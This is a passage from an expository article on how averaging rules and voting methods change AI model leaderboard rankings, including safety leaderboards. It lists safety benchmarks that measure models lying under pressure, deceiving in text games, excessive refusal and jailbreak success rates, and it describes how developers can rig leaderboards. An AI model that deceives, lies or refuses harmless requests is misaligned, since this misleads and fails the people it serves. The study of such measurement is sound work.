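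DeBERTa's means on GLUE (90.80, 86.25 and 84.78) pass the ordering test, but the gap between the first two is too large. By the approximation for the gap between the arithmetic and geometric means, a difference of 4.55 points requires scores with a standard deviation of about 29. DeBERTa's known scores all lie between 71.5 and 99.2, so their standard deviation can't exceed 13.9. The geometric mean must have included a much lower score.

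For SuperGLUE, Shavrina and Malykh list total scores of 894.40 for people and 882.55 for DeBERTa, but arithmetic means of 89.8 for people and 90.3 for DeBERTa. People could not have the higher total and the lower mean if both figures covered the same tests. The rankings differ because the totals cover ten columns and the means cover eight.

### How far rankings move

A cleaner test keeps the scores fixed and changes only the rule. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ATLAS*, did this for 26 language models that they had tested on long inputs. They sort the results into three categories:

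- Foundational tests cover basic operations, such as finding scattered facts in a long text.
- Application tests cover uses such as understanding code or remembering a conversation.
- Holistic tests contain realistic questions about long documents that can't be cut to a chosen length.

Each category score is an arithmetic mean, and the overall score is the harmonic mean of the three category scores. There is one ranking for inputs of up to 128,000 tokens (short pieces of text) and another for inputs of up to a million.

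To see whether the harmonic mean mattered, they replaced it with other rules and used Spearman's rank correlation to measure how closely the rankings agreed. The correlation is 1 when two rankings are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated.

| Rule replacing the harmonic mean | Correlation, to 128,000 tokens | Largest move | Correlation, to 1 million tokens | Largest move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
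| Geometric mean | 0.998 | 2 places | 0.999 | 1 place |
| Arithmetic mean | 0.995 | 3 places | 0.997 | 1 place |
| Lowest category score | 0.945 | 7 places | 0.988 | 2 places |

Huang and colleagues describe the harmonic mean as a cautious default that hardly affects the ranking. To illustrate its penalty for low scores, they give the harmonic mean of a model that scores 90, 90 and 30 as 50.6, but the correct value is 54.0. The error affects only this example, since the category scores of the leading models do reproduce their published totals.

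Recalculating the rankings from the category scores with the arithmetic mean instead of the harmonic mean reverses the order of 4 of the 325 pairs of models in each ranking. In the shorter range, three of the four reversed pairs include Kimi-Linear-48B, which scores 63.5, 47.8 and 29.4 on the three categories. It rises from 24th to 21st because its weak holistic score lowers the arithmetic mean less than the harmonic mean.

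This experiment probably understates how much a harmonic mean can change the rankings, because averaging within categories has already removed much of the unevenness in each model's scores. Over inputs of up to a million tokens, GPT-5.2 scores 98.0 at learning from examples in its input and 30.5 at question answering. Both capabilities belong to the application category, and the harmonic mean uses only that category's average of 48.2. Taking a harmonic mean of all the individual capabilities could change more models' ranks.

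Other choices in ATLAS affect the ranking more than the choice of final mean does. Extending the range from 128,000 to a million tokens changes the rank of 20 of the 26 models, with GPT-5.2 falling from fourth to eighth. Dropping the holistic category from the shorter-range ranking produces an order that has a 0.969 correlation with the original and moves one model six places.

Energy use is a harder test because it has no ceiling and varies enormously between models. In *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs*, Yang and Armour (2026) measured the electricity that graphics processors used while models ran seven benchmarks. They tested 86 sets of model weights, many both with and without extended reasoning. They summarize each model's score with an arithmetic mean but its energy use with a geometric mean.

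If energy use were totaled across the benchmarks, the programming test LiveCodeBench would account for 25% to 29% of a typical model's energy, and the instruction-following test IFEval for only 3% to 5%. Yang and Armour prefer the geometric mean because, under it, doubling the number of questions in a benchmark multiplies every model's result by the same factor and so does not change the ranking. Someone paying for electricity might still prefer the total, which is the energy needed to run the whole suite once.

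The two rules rank the models almost identically, with correlations of 0.985 to 0.995. Leaving out any one benchmark changes the rankings about as little, with correlations of 0.986 or more. Ranking models by how many tokens they generate, a common substitute for measuring energy, distorts the order far more, putting 18% to 24% of pairs in the wrong order.

These results agree with what Citron and colleagues found for SPEC CPU2000, but they don't hold for every kind of score. On Accelerate Bench, a tenth of the pairs of agents changed order. Agents there had speedups of 10× or more on a few tasks and no gain on others, so their results were far more uneven than the category averages in ATLAS.

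### An average chosen to change the ranking

Some evaluators choose a different mean because they want a different ranking. Search researchers usually score an engine on each query by its average precision. For every relevant document, they calculate the share of results up to that point that are relevant, then average those shares. The arithmetic mean of these scores over all queries is called mean average precision (MAP). An engine can have a good MAP while returning almost nothing useful for its hardest queries, and people tend to remember those failures.

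In 2004 the TREC evaluations therefore introduced GMAP, the geometric mean of average precision, in a set of experiments on difficult queries. Two hypothetical engines show the intended effect:

| | Query 1 | Query 2 | Query 3 | Query 4 | MAP | GMAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engine A | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.01 | 0.378 | 0.186 |
| Engine B | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.300 | 0.282 |

Engine A is better on three of the four queries, but GMAP ranks it lower because it fails on the last. Doubling its score on that query, from 0.01 to 0.02, would raise its GMAP as much as doubling any of its other scores, but would add only 0.0025 to its MAP.

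An engine that finds nothing relevant for a query has an average precision of zero, which would make its GMAP zero, so TREC's software sets a floor of 0.00001. If an engine's average precision falls from 0.1 to that floor on one of 50 queries, its GMAP drops by 17% and its MAP drops by 0.002.

An adjusted geometric mean had a modest measured benefit in Ravana and Moffat's comparison, where it improved the consistency of rankings less reliably than standardising the scores did.

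### High correlations and changed winners

A correlation of 0.995 sounds as if it rules out a new winner, but it doesn't. For n models without ties, Spearman's correlation is

1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n(n² − 1))

where d is the number of places each model moves. If the top two of 26 models swap, each moves one place and the sum is 2. The correlation is then 0.9993. If the winner drops to fourth and the next three each move up one, the sum is 12 and the correlation is still 0.996. With 100 models, a swap at the top leaves it at 0.99999.

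The formula weights every place in the table equally, whereas most readers care about the first few. It also counts pairs of models that any reasonable average would put in the same order. In ATLAS's million-token ranking, overall scores run from 15.8 to 70.5, and most pairs of models are far enough apart to keep their order under any of the means. These pairs keep the correlation high, but the top three models are within 3 points of one another.

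| Inputs up to 1 million tokens | Foundational | Application | Holistic | Arithmetic | Geometric | Harmonic | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.2 | 64.0 | 71.7 | 71.0 | 70.8 | 70.5 | 64.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 66.3 | 66.4 | 73.4 | 68.7 | 68.6 | 68.5 | 66.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 78.6 | 56.3 | 72.5 | 69.2 | 68.5 | 67.8 | 56.3 |

GPT-5.5 ranks second by the arithmetic mean and third by the other two means. The arithmetic and harmonic rankings have a correlation of 0.997 across all 26 models, but only 0.5 among GPT-5.5, Gemini and Claude. Ranking by the lowest category score puts Gemini first instead of Claude, because Gemini scores at least 66 in every category and Claude scores 64.0 in application. The correlation for that rule is 0.988.

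The swap for second place is also within the margin of error. Huang and colleagues report 95% intervals of about 1.4 points either side of the harmonic scores for Gemini and GPT-5.5, and the scores are only 0.75 points apart. Models this close can change places when a different type of mean is used, and they could also do so if someone repeated the tests with different questions.

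## Counting wins instead of averaging scores

Some leaderboards avoid choosing between the three means by counting only which models beat which on each task and ignoring the size of the scores. Changing a task's units or scale therefore can't change its weight. However, a lead of 0.1 points counts as much as a lead of 50, and the order of two models can depend on which other models are on the leaderboard.

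### Win rates as average ranks

A model's win rate on a task is the share of the other models that it beats. If n models take the task without ties, the model in place r beats n − r of the n − 1 others, so its win rate is

(n − r) / (n − 1)

The mean win rate is the arithmetic mean of these shares across tasks. With n models, it equals (n − the model's average place) / (n − 1), so it ranks models by their average place.

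The Borda count, a voting rule from the 18th century, ranks n models on each task and gives n − 1 points to the first, n − 2 to the second and so on down to zero, then adds up each model's points across tasks. When there are no ties, a model's points on a task equal the number of models it beats, so the Borda count produces the same order as the mean win rate. According to Gordienko and colleagues, the best-known leaderboard to use it is MTEB, which compares embedding models (models that turn text into lists of numbers for uses such as search).

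Ranks give a saturated task as much influence as any other. In the earlier example, model A leads B 98 to 96 on a saturated task and trails it 40 to 60 on a hard one. B is nine points ahead on the arithmetic mean, but the two models have equal win rates, because each beats the other once and both beat model C twice.

### How other models change the order

Suppose four models finish three tasks in these places:

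| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Win rate among all four | Win rate between A and B alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1st | 1st | 4th | 6/9 | 2/3 |
| B | 2nd | 2nd | 1st | 7/9 | 1/3 |
| C | 3rd | 3rd | 2nd | 4/9 | |
| D | 4th | 4th | 3rd | 1/9 | |

A beats B on two of the three tasks, so A leads when they are the only models. Adding C and D puts B ahead, even though A's and B's answers have not changed. C and D finish between B and A on task 3, so A is now three places behind B there, but still only one place ahead of B on each of the other two tasks.

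The arithmetic, geometric and harmonic means don't have this problem, because a model's average depends only on its own scores unless the leaderboard rescales scores by the best and worst results observed.

### Why HELM changed its rule

HELM (Holistic Evaluation of Language Models) is an evaluation framework from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM). Its early leaderboards, HELM Classic and HELM Lite, used the mean win rate because their tests had different metrics that were hard to average. A later leaderboard ranks models by mean score instead. Stanford CRFM's *HELM Capabilities* (2025), the post that announced it, explains that CRFM switched because the mean win rate depends on which models are being compared and because small changes in scores can alter it by swapping ranks.

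Scores must be on a common scale before they can be averaged. Four of the five tests in HELM Capabilities already produce scores between 0 and 1. On the fifth, WildBench, AI judges rate conversations from 1 to 10, so HELM subtracts 1 from the rating and divides by 9. A rating of 7 becomes 0.67, and each extra rating point adds about 0.022 to the overall mean.

HELM's Long Context leaderboard, from September 2025, shows how much the choice can matter. It compares 11 models on five tests with very long inputs, using 100 examples per test. The table gives the published scores of the top five models and each one's win rate against the other ten, recalculated counting a tie as half a win.

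| Model | SQuAD | HotPotQA | En.MC | En.Sum | MRCR | Mean score | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.88 | 0.70 | 0.97 | 0.174 | 0.214 | 0.588 | 0.92 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.82 | 0.64 | 0.82 | 0.160 | 0.208 | 0.530 | 0.65 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.85 | 0.55 | 0.87 | 0.151 | 0.216 | 0.527 | 0.70 |
| Palmyra X5 | 0.78 | 0.57 | 0.87 | 0.146 | 0.256 | 0.525 | 0.67 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.78 | 0.55 | 0.89 | 0.161 | 0.215 | 0.519 | 0.72 |

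GPT-4.1 ranks first on both measures, but GPT-4.1 mini falls from second on the mean score to fifth on the win rate, and Llama 4 Maverick rises from fifth to second. GPT-4.1 mini is second on the mean score largely because it leads the three models below it by 7 to 9 points on HotPotQA. Maverick beats GPT-4.1 mini by 0.001 on En.Sum, a summarising test, and the win rate counts this as a full win.

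These results support both of HELM's reasons. If Gemini 2.0 Flash had scored 0.213 on MRCR instead of 0.216, its mean would have fallen by 0.0006, but it would have lost two more comparisons and dropped from third to fourth on win rate. Maverick's lead over Gemini also depends on the six weaker models. If the top five are compared only with one another, Maverick and Gemini have equal win rates.

The mean score also has a weakness here, because En.Sum has little effect on it. Scores on that test range only from 0.110 to 0.176 across the 11 models, so they can move a model's mean by at most 0.013. Win rates would better suit someone who wants summarising to count as much as question answering.

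HELM kept the mean score for its Arabic leaderboard in December 2025. The framework is now in maintenance mode, according to Stanford CRFM's *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models (HELM)*.

### Publishing both kinds of score

The forecasting benchmark fev-bench reports a win rate and a skill score. Shchur and colleagues consider the win rate intuitive because it is the probability that a model has a smaller error than another randomly chosen model on a randomly chosen task. But it ignores how much the errors differ, and it changes when new models are added. They therefore add the skill score, which is 1 minus the geometric mean of the model's errors relative to a simple baseline. A skill score of 0.3 means that the model's errors are typically 30% smaller than the baseline's.

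Win rate and the geometric mean can rank two models in opposite orders. Suppose one model's errors are 1% smaller than another's on 60 tasks and twice as large on the other 40. The first model wins 60% of the comparisons, but the geometric mean of its errors is 31% larger. A reader who sees both numbers can tell that the first model is usually slightly better but sometimes much worse.

Shchur and colleagues also publish both measures for each pair of models, and these pairwise results don't depend on which other models are included. They calculate 95% intervals by redrawing the 100 tasks at random 1,000 times. If the top model's interval lies above 50% against every rival, its lead is unlikely to be due to the particular tasks they chose.

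### Arrow's theorem

In 1950 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no rule for combining rankings can meet four modest conditions at once. For a leaderboard with at least three models and two tasks, they are:

- The rule produces a consistent overall ranking from any combination of task rankings.
- If every task ranks A above B, so does the overall ranking.
- The overall order of A and B depends only on how each task orders those two.
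- No single task always decides the overall order.

The mean win rate fails the third condition, as the four-model example showed. Pairwise majority, which puts A above B if A wins on more tasks, meets the third condition but fails the first, because its results can go round in a circle. Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Arrow*, found a circle in HELM's results for formal logic, one of 57 subjects in the exam-style benchmark MMLU. They ranked the models by three metrics and treated each metric as a voter:

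| Metric | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | GPT-4 | Qwen1.5 | GPT-3.5 |
| Time taken | Qwen1.5 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
| Length of output | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Qwen1.5 |

GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5 on two of three metrics, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5 on two, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 on two. Trying different sets of three metrics revealed circles like this in 51 of the 57 subjects.

Ranking models by their average rank avoids circles, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, but the order of two models can then depend on which other models are included. On high-school world history, adding Llama-2 to a comparison of 15 models moved Claude 3 Opus from third to fifth, behind Qwen1.5 and GPT-3.5. Llama-2 was less accurate than all 15 but faster than Claude 3 Opus. Similar changes of order occurred in 44 subjects.

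Arrow's theorem applies only to rules that discard everything except the rankings, so it doesn't rule out a fair leaderboard. *Absolute Ranking* (2024), a paper on comparing optimisation algorithms, points out that benchmarks also have the raw results, so their designers don't have to use relative ranks. The arithmetic mean meets the last three conditions if the third is restated to let the order of A and B depend on those two models' scores. But using raw scores this way requires them to be comparable across tasks. If every task has its own arbitrary unit and zero, no continuous ranking can use more than one task.

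The theorem also covers every possible combination of rankings. A rule must fail on some of them, but those may look nothing like the results of real models.

### When majority votes are consistent

*Beyond Arrow* identifies three patterns in the metrics' rankings that rule out circles:

- Single-peaked: the models can be lined up, for example from small to large, so that each metric has one favourite and ranks models lower the further they are from it on either side.
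- Group-separable: in any set of three or more models, there is some group that every metric places entirely above or entirely below the rest.
- Distance-restricted: any two metrics disagree about the order of at most one pair of models.

The first two guarantees require an odd number of metrics. Under any of the three patterns, pairwise majority gives a consistent ranking and meets Arrow's other conditions.

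On MMLU's human aging questions, for instance, one version of GPT-4 ranks first on accuracy, GPT-3.5 on speed, and another version of GPT-4 on output length. The rankings are still single-peaked, with the latter GPT-4 version in the middle, and that model beats each of the others on two of the three metrics.

Gordienko and colleagues checked how often the patterns occur in HELM's MMLU results, using 83 sets of models. With three metrics, the shares were:

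| Metrics | Single-peaked | Group-separable | Consistent majority ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three for accuracy | 99.98% | 99.77% | 100% |
| Two for accuracy, one for efficiency | 82.39% | 88.33% | 99.94% |
| One for accuracy, two for efficiency | 39.79% | 53.61% | 80.84% |

The patterns are thus most common where the metrics measure nearly the same thing and a vote is least needed. They also became rarer as the number of models grew. Sixty of the 83 sets were random groups of three to five models, so these figures probably overstate how common the patterns would be on a leaderboard with dozens of models.

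A majority ranking can be consistent without fitting any of the patterns. On OpenML, a collection of machine-learning datasets, only four of 80 datasets fitted a pattern, but 40 gave a consistent majority ranking. On another 21, one model beat all the others even though the full ranking contained a circle. Gordienko and colleagues therefore recommend testing the majority results directly if no pattern fits, and publishing a shortlist if no model beats all the others.

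### What voting rules change on real benchmarks

*What are the best systems?* (Colombo, Noiry and colleagues, 2022) proposes ranking language systems in the order that has the fewest pairwise disagreements with the task rankings. This order, called the Kemeny consensus, is very slow to compute when there are many systems, so the paper approximates it with the Borda count.

In their example, three systems (A, B and C) are scored on six tasks, with lower scores being better. The arithmetic mean ranks them A, B, C, while the Borda count ranks them C, B, A. Scores on one task range from 10 to 15, while scores on the others are 5 or less, so this one task determines the ranking by mean. Without it, the mean would also rank them C, B, A.

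They also simulated 20 systems on 20 tasks and reversed the true order on some of them. With the mean, reversing 2, 3 or 5 tasks, depending on how far apart the systems were, was enough to put more than three quarters of the pairs in the wrong order. It took 5, 7 or 10 reversed tasks when they applied the Borda count to all the individual test examples at once, and 10 or 11 when they applied it first within tasks and then across them.

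The simulation exaggerates the advantage of ranks because neighbouring systems were 1 point apart on the reversed tasks but usually closer on the others, which gave each reversed task extra weight in the mean. Colombo and colleagues also report that their method and the mean led to different conclusions on ten real benchmarks.

*Vote'n'Rank* (Rofin, Mikhailov and colleagues, 2022) applied several voting rules to the GLUE leaderboard, with 30 systems, and SuperGLUE, with 22. The plurality rule counts only first places. The Dowdall rule gives 1 point for first place, 1/2 for second, 1/3 for third and so on. Copeland's rule scores each system by the number of systems it beats by majority minus the number that beat it. Minimax ranks each system by its worst majority defeat.

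To measure how much each rule's rankings depend on which other systems are included, they started with two randomly chosen systems, added the rest one at a time, and counted how often a new system changed the order of the earlier ones. The table shows averages over 50 repetitions.

| Rule | Same winner as the arithmetic mean on GLUE | On SuperGLUE | Order changes in 28 additions, GLUE | In 20 additions, SuperGLUE |
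|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric mean | Yes | Yes | 0 | 0 |
| Borda | Yes | Yes | 8.0 | 5.4 |
| Dowdall | Yes | No | 9.1 | 4.2 |
| Plurality | Yes | No | 5.3 | 2.0 |
| Minimax | Yes | Yes | 2.9 | 1.1 |
| Copeland | Yes | No | 2.8 | 0.9 |

All five voting rules chose the same winner as averaging on GLUE, but three of them chose a different one on SuperGLUE. The human baseline rose by up to 13 places on GLUE, and the plurality and Dowdall rules ranked it second because it had the best score on several tasks. Under the Borda count, more than a quarter of new systems changed the order of those already on the leaderboard. This happened less often under plurality and minimax, but those rules left most systems tied.

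Rofin and colleagues also report low correlations between the full rankings, which would mean that much more than the winner changes, but at least one of these correlations must be wrong. They give a correlation of 0.45 between the arithmetic and geometric rankings on SuperGLUE, using Kendall's measure, which is 1 minus twice the share of pairs in opposite orders. But they also report that the two means agree on the winner, the top three, the top five, the top seven and the bottom five. Given that agreement, the correlation could not be below 0.50, even if the two rankings reversed every pair whose order it leaves open. The changes of winner are therefore safer evidence than the correlations.

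### How hard each rule is to rig

A developer can raise a model's rank by training it on the test questions. Gordienko and colleagues measure a leaderboard's resistance to such rigging by the smallest number of tasks a developer must train on to bring a given model to first place. They assume that training affects only the model's scores on the chosen tasks and never lowers them. In their experiments, training raises each of these scores to 100%.

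For the arithmetic mean, the developer's best strategy is to train on the tasks where the model can gain the most points, starting with the largest possible gain, until the total gain covers the gap to the leader. That gap is the difference between the two averages multiplied by the number of tasks. Suppose the leader averages 70 on ten tasks and the developer's model averages 60, with 30 and 45 on its two worst. The model needs 100 more points, and those two tasks can supply 70 + 55 = 125, so two tasks are enough. The same method works for the geometric mean if the developer adds up gains in the logarithms of the scores.

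With the mean win rate, the model has to overtake its rivals on many tasks. A middling model wins about half its comparisons, so a perfect score on one task raises its win rate on that task by about 0.5. If the leader's win rate is 0.95, the model needs an average gain of about 0.45 to match it, which means training on roughly nine tasks in ten.

Gordienko and colleagues calculated the measure for each of 22 models on 57 subjects in MMLU, and for each of 4,507 models from Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard on 24 reasoning tasks in BIG-Bench Hard (BBH).

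| Rule | Tasks needed for the median model, MMLU | BBH | Models that could come first with five tasks or fewer, MMLU | BBH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 16 (28%) | 13 (54%) | 14% | 0.98% |
| Median score | 23 (40%) | 12 (50%) | 9% | 1.04% |
| Pairwise majority | 29 (51%) | 12 (50%) | 5% | 0.33% |
| Mean win rate | 44.5 (78%) | 22 (92%) | 5% | 0.49% |

The mean win rate is by far the hardest rule to rig for a typical model. But the models near the top matter more, because a typical model's developer has little hope of first place. Among models that need five tasks or fewer, the win rate has no advantage over pairwise majority. On MMLU, the difference between 14% and 5% is only two models.

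Finding the smallest set of tasks under the mean win rate is computationally very hard in general, but standard software did it for both suites, so this difficulty offers little protection.

A model's score on this measure also depends on which other models are entered. In the four-model example, C and D finish directly behind B on every task, as two slightly weaker versions of B might. B's developer could take first place from A by submitting two such versions, without training B on test questions. The extra entries would not change the order of A and B under pairwise majority or any of the three means. Related entries are common on open leaderboards, and the 4,507 models in the BBH results came from only 718 accounts.

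## Averaging in safety leaderboards

Testers can report a safety result as a safe rate or a harmful rate. A model that responds safely in 99% of cases responds harmfully in 1%. As with accuracy and error rates, the choice can change the ranking under the geometric and harmonic means but not under the arithmetic mean. Suppose two models take tests in two hazard categories:

| | Category 1 | Category 2 | Arithmetic | Geometric | Harmonic |
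|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model P, safe rate | 99 | 80 | 89.5 | 89.0 | 88.5 |
| Model Q, safe rate | 90 | 90 | 90.0 | 90.0 | 90.0 |
| Model P, harmful rate | 1 | 20 | 10.5 | 4.5 | 1.9 |
| Model Q, harmful rate | 10 | 10 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |

Q leads on all three means of the safe rates. On harmful rates, where lower is better, Q still leads on the arithmetic mean, but P is far ahead on the other two.

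The geometric and harmonic means depend most on a model's lowest category rate. They therefore penalise uneven performance when they average safe rates, because the lowest rate comes from the worst category, but reward it when they average harmful rates, because the lowest rate then comes from the best category. For example, a model with harmful rates of 0% and 50% in two categories has a geometric mean of 0%, the same as a model with 0% in both.

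Using safe rates avoids this problem, but the penalty is then tiny for mostly safe models. A model with safe rates of 99% and 95% has an arithmetic mean of 97.00% and a geometric mean of 96.98%. The two means are close because the logarithm of 1 − h is close to −h when the harmful rate h is small, so averaging the logarithms is almost the same as averaging the harmful rates.

### What each rule estimates

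Three of the possible rules answer definite questions about P and Q:

| Question | Calculation | P | Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often will the model respond harmfully, if both categories are equally common? | Arithmetic mean of harmful rates | 10.5% | 10.0% |
| How likely is it to pass one independent trial in each category? | Product of safe rates | 79.2% | 81.0% |
| How often will it fail an adversary who picks its weakest category? | Highest harmful rate | 20% | 10% |

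Q does better on all three, but the first two results depend on how the categories are weighted. If the weights reflect how often each kind of request occurs and how much damage a harmful response does, the arithmetic mean of the harmful-response rates measures expected harm. On this measure, P does better than Q when category 1 has more than 10/19 (about 53%) of the weight.

The product gives the same ranking as the geometric mean of safe rates, which is its n-th root. The product would also favour P if category 1 had more than about 1.24 trials for each trial in category 2. The calculation assumes that failures are independent. If one weakness causes failures in both categories, the chance of passing both trials is higher than the product.

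Multiplying a model's harmful rates gives the chance that it fails both trials, which is 0.2% for P and 1% for Q. The geometric mean of harmful rates ranks models in the same order as this product, so it suits only the unusual case where damage requires a failure in every category.

An adversary can also try more than once. With ten independent attempts on the weakest category, the chance of at least one harmful response is 89% for P and 65% for Q. In Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, a single attempt gets past the safeguards against chemical misuse 5.7% of the time for Gemini 4 Neon and 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra. If attempts were independent, at least one of ten would succeed 44% of the time for Gemini and 13% for Astra. Real attempts are not independent, because attackers learn from failures and developers can block accounts.

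### AILuminate

AILuminate is a safety benchmark from MLCommons, a consortium that develops AI benchmarks. It covers twelve hazard categories, including violent crimes, privacy and self-harm. According to MLCommons, the official test uses 12,000 private prompts. The score is the percentage of responses that violate a written standard:

violating rate = 100 × violating responses / all responses

Each category has 1,000 prompts, so this equals the arithmetic mean of the twelve category rates. MLCommons then divides it by the rate of a reference system, which it bases on the two safest open-weight models with fewer than 15 billion parameters, and converts the ratio into a grade:

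| Grade | Violating responses |
|---|---|
| Excellent | Below 0.1% of all responses |
| Very Good | Less than 0.5 times the reference |
| Good | 0.5 to 1.5 times the reference |
| Fair | More than 1.5 times the reference |
| Poor | More than 3 times the reference |

MLCommons also grades each hazard separately, and a system can get a high overall grade despite a very low grade on one hazard. Suppose the reference system's rate of unsafe responses is 2% on every hazard. A system with a rate of 0.4% on eleven hazards and 7% on the twelfth averages 0.95%, or 0.475 times the reference rate, so its overall grade is Very Good even though it is Poor on one hazard. A second system with a rate of 1.1% on every hazard is Good on each one and Good overall. The geometric mean of the safe-response rates would still rank the first system higher, at 99.03% to 98.90%. Ranking systems by their worst hazard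 would put the second system ahead.

This reversal is only a possibility. Readers can't re-rank the systems under another rule to check, because the public results give grades and not the underlying rates. On MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model*, Gemma 2 9b and Phi 3.5 Mini are both graded Good, and readers can't tell which has the lower rate. The page also lists three systems whose developers prohibited testing or asked MLCommons to leave out their results.

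MLCommons warns that a good grade doesn't show that a model is safe, only that the test found no critical weakness. The main test covers naive and moderately knowledgeable users. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, several frontier models were graded Good or Very Good under normal use, but safety performance fell for every model tested with adversarial prompts.

### HELM Safety

*HELM Safety* (Kaiyom, Ahmed et al., 2024) introduced a collection of five safety tests within Stanford's HELM framework. Each test has a score from 0 to 1, with 1 the safest, and the overall score is their arithmetic mean. HarmBench, SimpleSafetyTests and Anthropic Red Team check whether models refuse harmful requests. BBQ measures social bias. XSTest mixes harmful prompts with harmless ones that sound dangerous, so models lose points for excessive caution as well as for unsafe answers.

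The table shows averages recalculated from results that the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) collected in May 2026. "Red Team" stands for Anthropic Red Team.

| Model | HarmBench | SimpleSafetyTests | BBQ | Red Team | XSTest | Arithmetic | Geometric | Harmonic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6 Max | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.978 | 0.978 | 0.978 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.974 | 0.974 | 0.974 |
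| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.962 | 0.962 | 0.961 |
| Grok 4.3 | 0.91 | 0.98 | 0.63 | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.874 | 0.863 | 0.852 |
| GLM 5.1 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.46 | 0.812 | 0.783 | 0.750 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.68 | 0.98 | 0.49 | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.806 | 0.780 | 0.750 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.00 | 0.94 | 0.75 | 0.698 | 0 | 0 |
| Mistral Large | 0.47 | 0.91 | 0.14 | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.672 | 0.551 | 0.399 |

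Apart from Gemini, the models keep their order under the geometric mean. Under the harmonic mean, GLM and DeepSeek are too close to rank from scores rounded to two decimal places. Ranking by the lowest score puts DeepSeek ahead of GLM, 0.49 to 0.46.

Whether to count Gemini's zero matters more than which mean is used. Gemini's published average of 0.87 matches the mean of its other four scores and ties it with Grok, but Grok averages 0.94 on those same four tests. If the zero counts, Gemini falls to seventh on the arithmetic mean and last on the geometric mean. An accuracy of exactly zero probably reflects a problem with the answer format or the run itself, since even guessing would get some answers right. Leaving out the test is then reasonable, but only if it is left out for every model.

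Taking the geometric mean of the shortfalls from 1 instead of the scores would make it useless. On these rounded figures, Qwen, GPT-5.5, Opus and GLM each have a perfect score on one test, so all four would have a mean shortfall of zero and tie for first, even though GLM has a shortfall of 0.54 on XSTest.

Stanford AIMS lists 100 items for *SimpleSafetyTests* and 995 for *Anthropic Red Team*. If a leaderboard gives the two tests equal weight, each response on *SimpleSafetyTests* counts about ten times as much as one on *Anthropic Red Team*.

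The tests also overlap. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) analysed eight safety benchmarks and 192 models, and found that three factors explain most of the variation between models: how strict they are about refusing, how truthful they are, and how they handle harm that depends on context. Three of HELM Safety's five tests are mainly about refusing harmful requests, so that ability has at least 60% of the weight.

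### AIR-Bench

AIR-Bench, another HELM safety leaderboard, measures how often models refuse requests that break government rules or company policies. It averages 5,694 tests, which fall into four domains. The Future of Life Institute (2025) listed the domain scores of eight models in November 2025. Their order is the same under the arithmetic, geometric and harmonic means of the four domains. Ranking by the lowest domain changes the order of three of the 28 pairs:

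| Model | System and operational | Content safety | Societal | Legal and rights | Arithmetic | Geometric | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 235B | 0.61 | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.61 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.83 | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.64 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 0.29 | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.29 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.28 | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.59 | 0.48 | 0.46 | 0.28 |
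| Grok 4 | 0.30 | 0.51 | 0.32 | 0.49 | 0.41 | 0.39 | 0.30 |

Ranking models by their lowest domain score moves Gemini above Qwen, and Grok from last place to above GLM and DeepSeek. Grok's rise counts against this rule, because Grok leads those two models by only 0.01 or 0.02 in the lowest-scoring domain and trails both in the other three.

The institute's 2026 figures contain an error. They list Gemini 3.1 Pro's overall AIR-Bench score as 0.77, which is below all four of its domain scores (0.81 to 0.85).

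### The Center for AI Safety's dashboard

The Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, publishes a Risk Index that covers six tests. According to its *AI Safety Newsletter #66*, the index averages the scores on a scale from 0 to 100, where lower is safer. The table uses the results that the Future of Life Institute collected in May 2026.

| | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | Grok 4.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
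| Agent Red Teaming (vulnerability to attack) | 44.5 | 41.5 | 90.1 |
| Virology Capabilities Test (failure to refuse) | 42.3 | 84.0 | 43.9 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (miscalibrated confidence) | 28.1 | 41.9 | 42.5 |
| MASK (lying under pressure) | 17.1 | 9.9 | 48.3 |
| Machiavelli (deception in text games) | 56.0 | 52.0 | 53.7 |
| TextQuests (harmful acts in text games) | 20.8 | 24.4 | 3.9 |
| Arithmetic mean of risk | 34.8 | 42.3 | 47.1 |
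| Geometric mean of risk | 31.9 | 35.0 | 34.5 |
| Geometric mean of 100 minus risk (higher is safer) | 63.7 | 51.1 | 44.1 |

GPT-5.5 is safer than Grok by 4.8 points on the published average, but Grok is slightly safer on the geometric mean of the same risk scores. Grok leads there because its risk score on TextQuests is only 3.9, less than a sixth of GPT-5.5's. Subtracting each score from 100 before taking the geometric mean puts GPT-5.5 clearly ahead again. If Grok's TextQuests score had been 4.3, GPT-5.5 would have led on all three measures.

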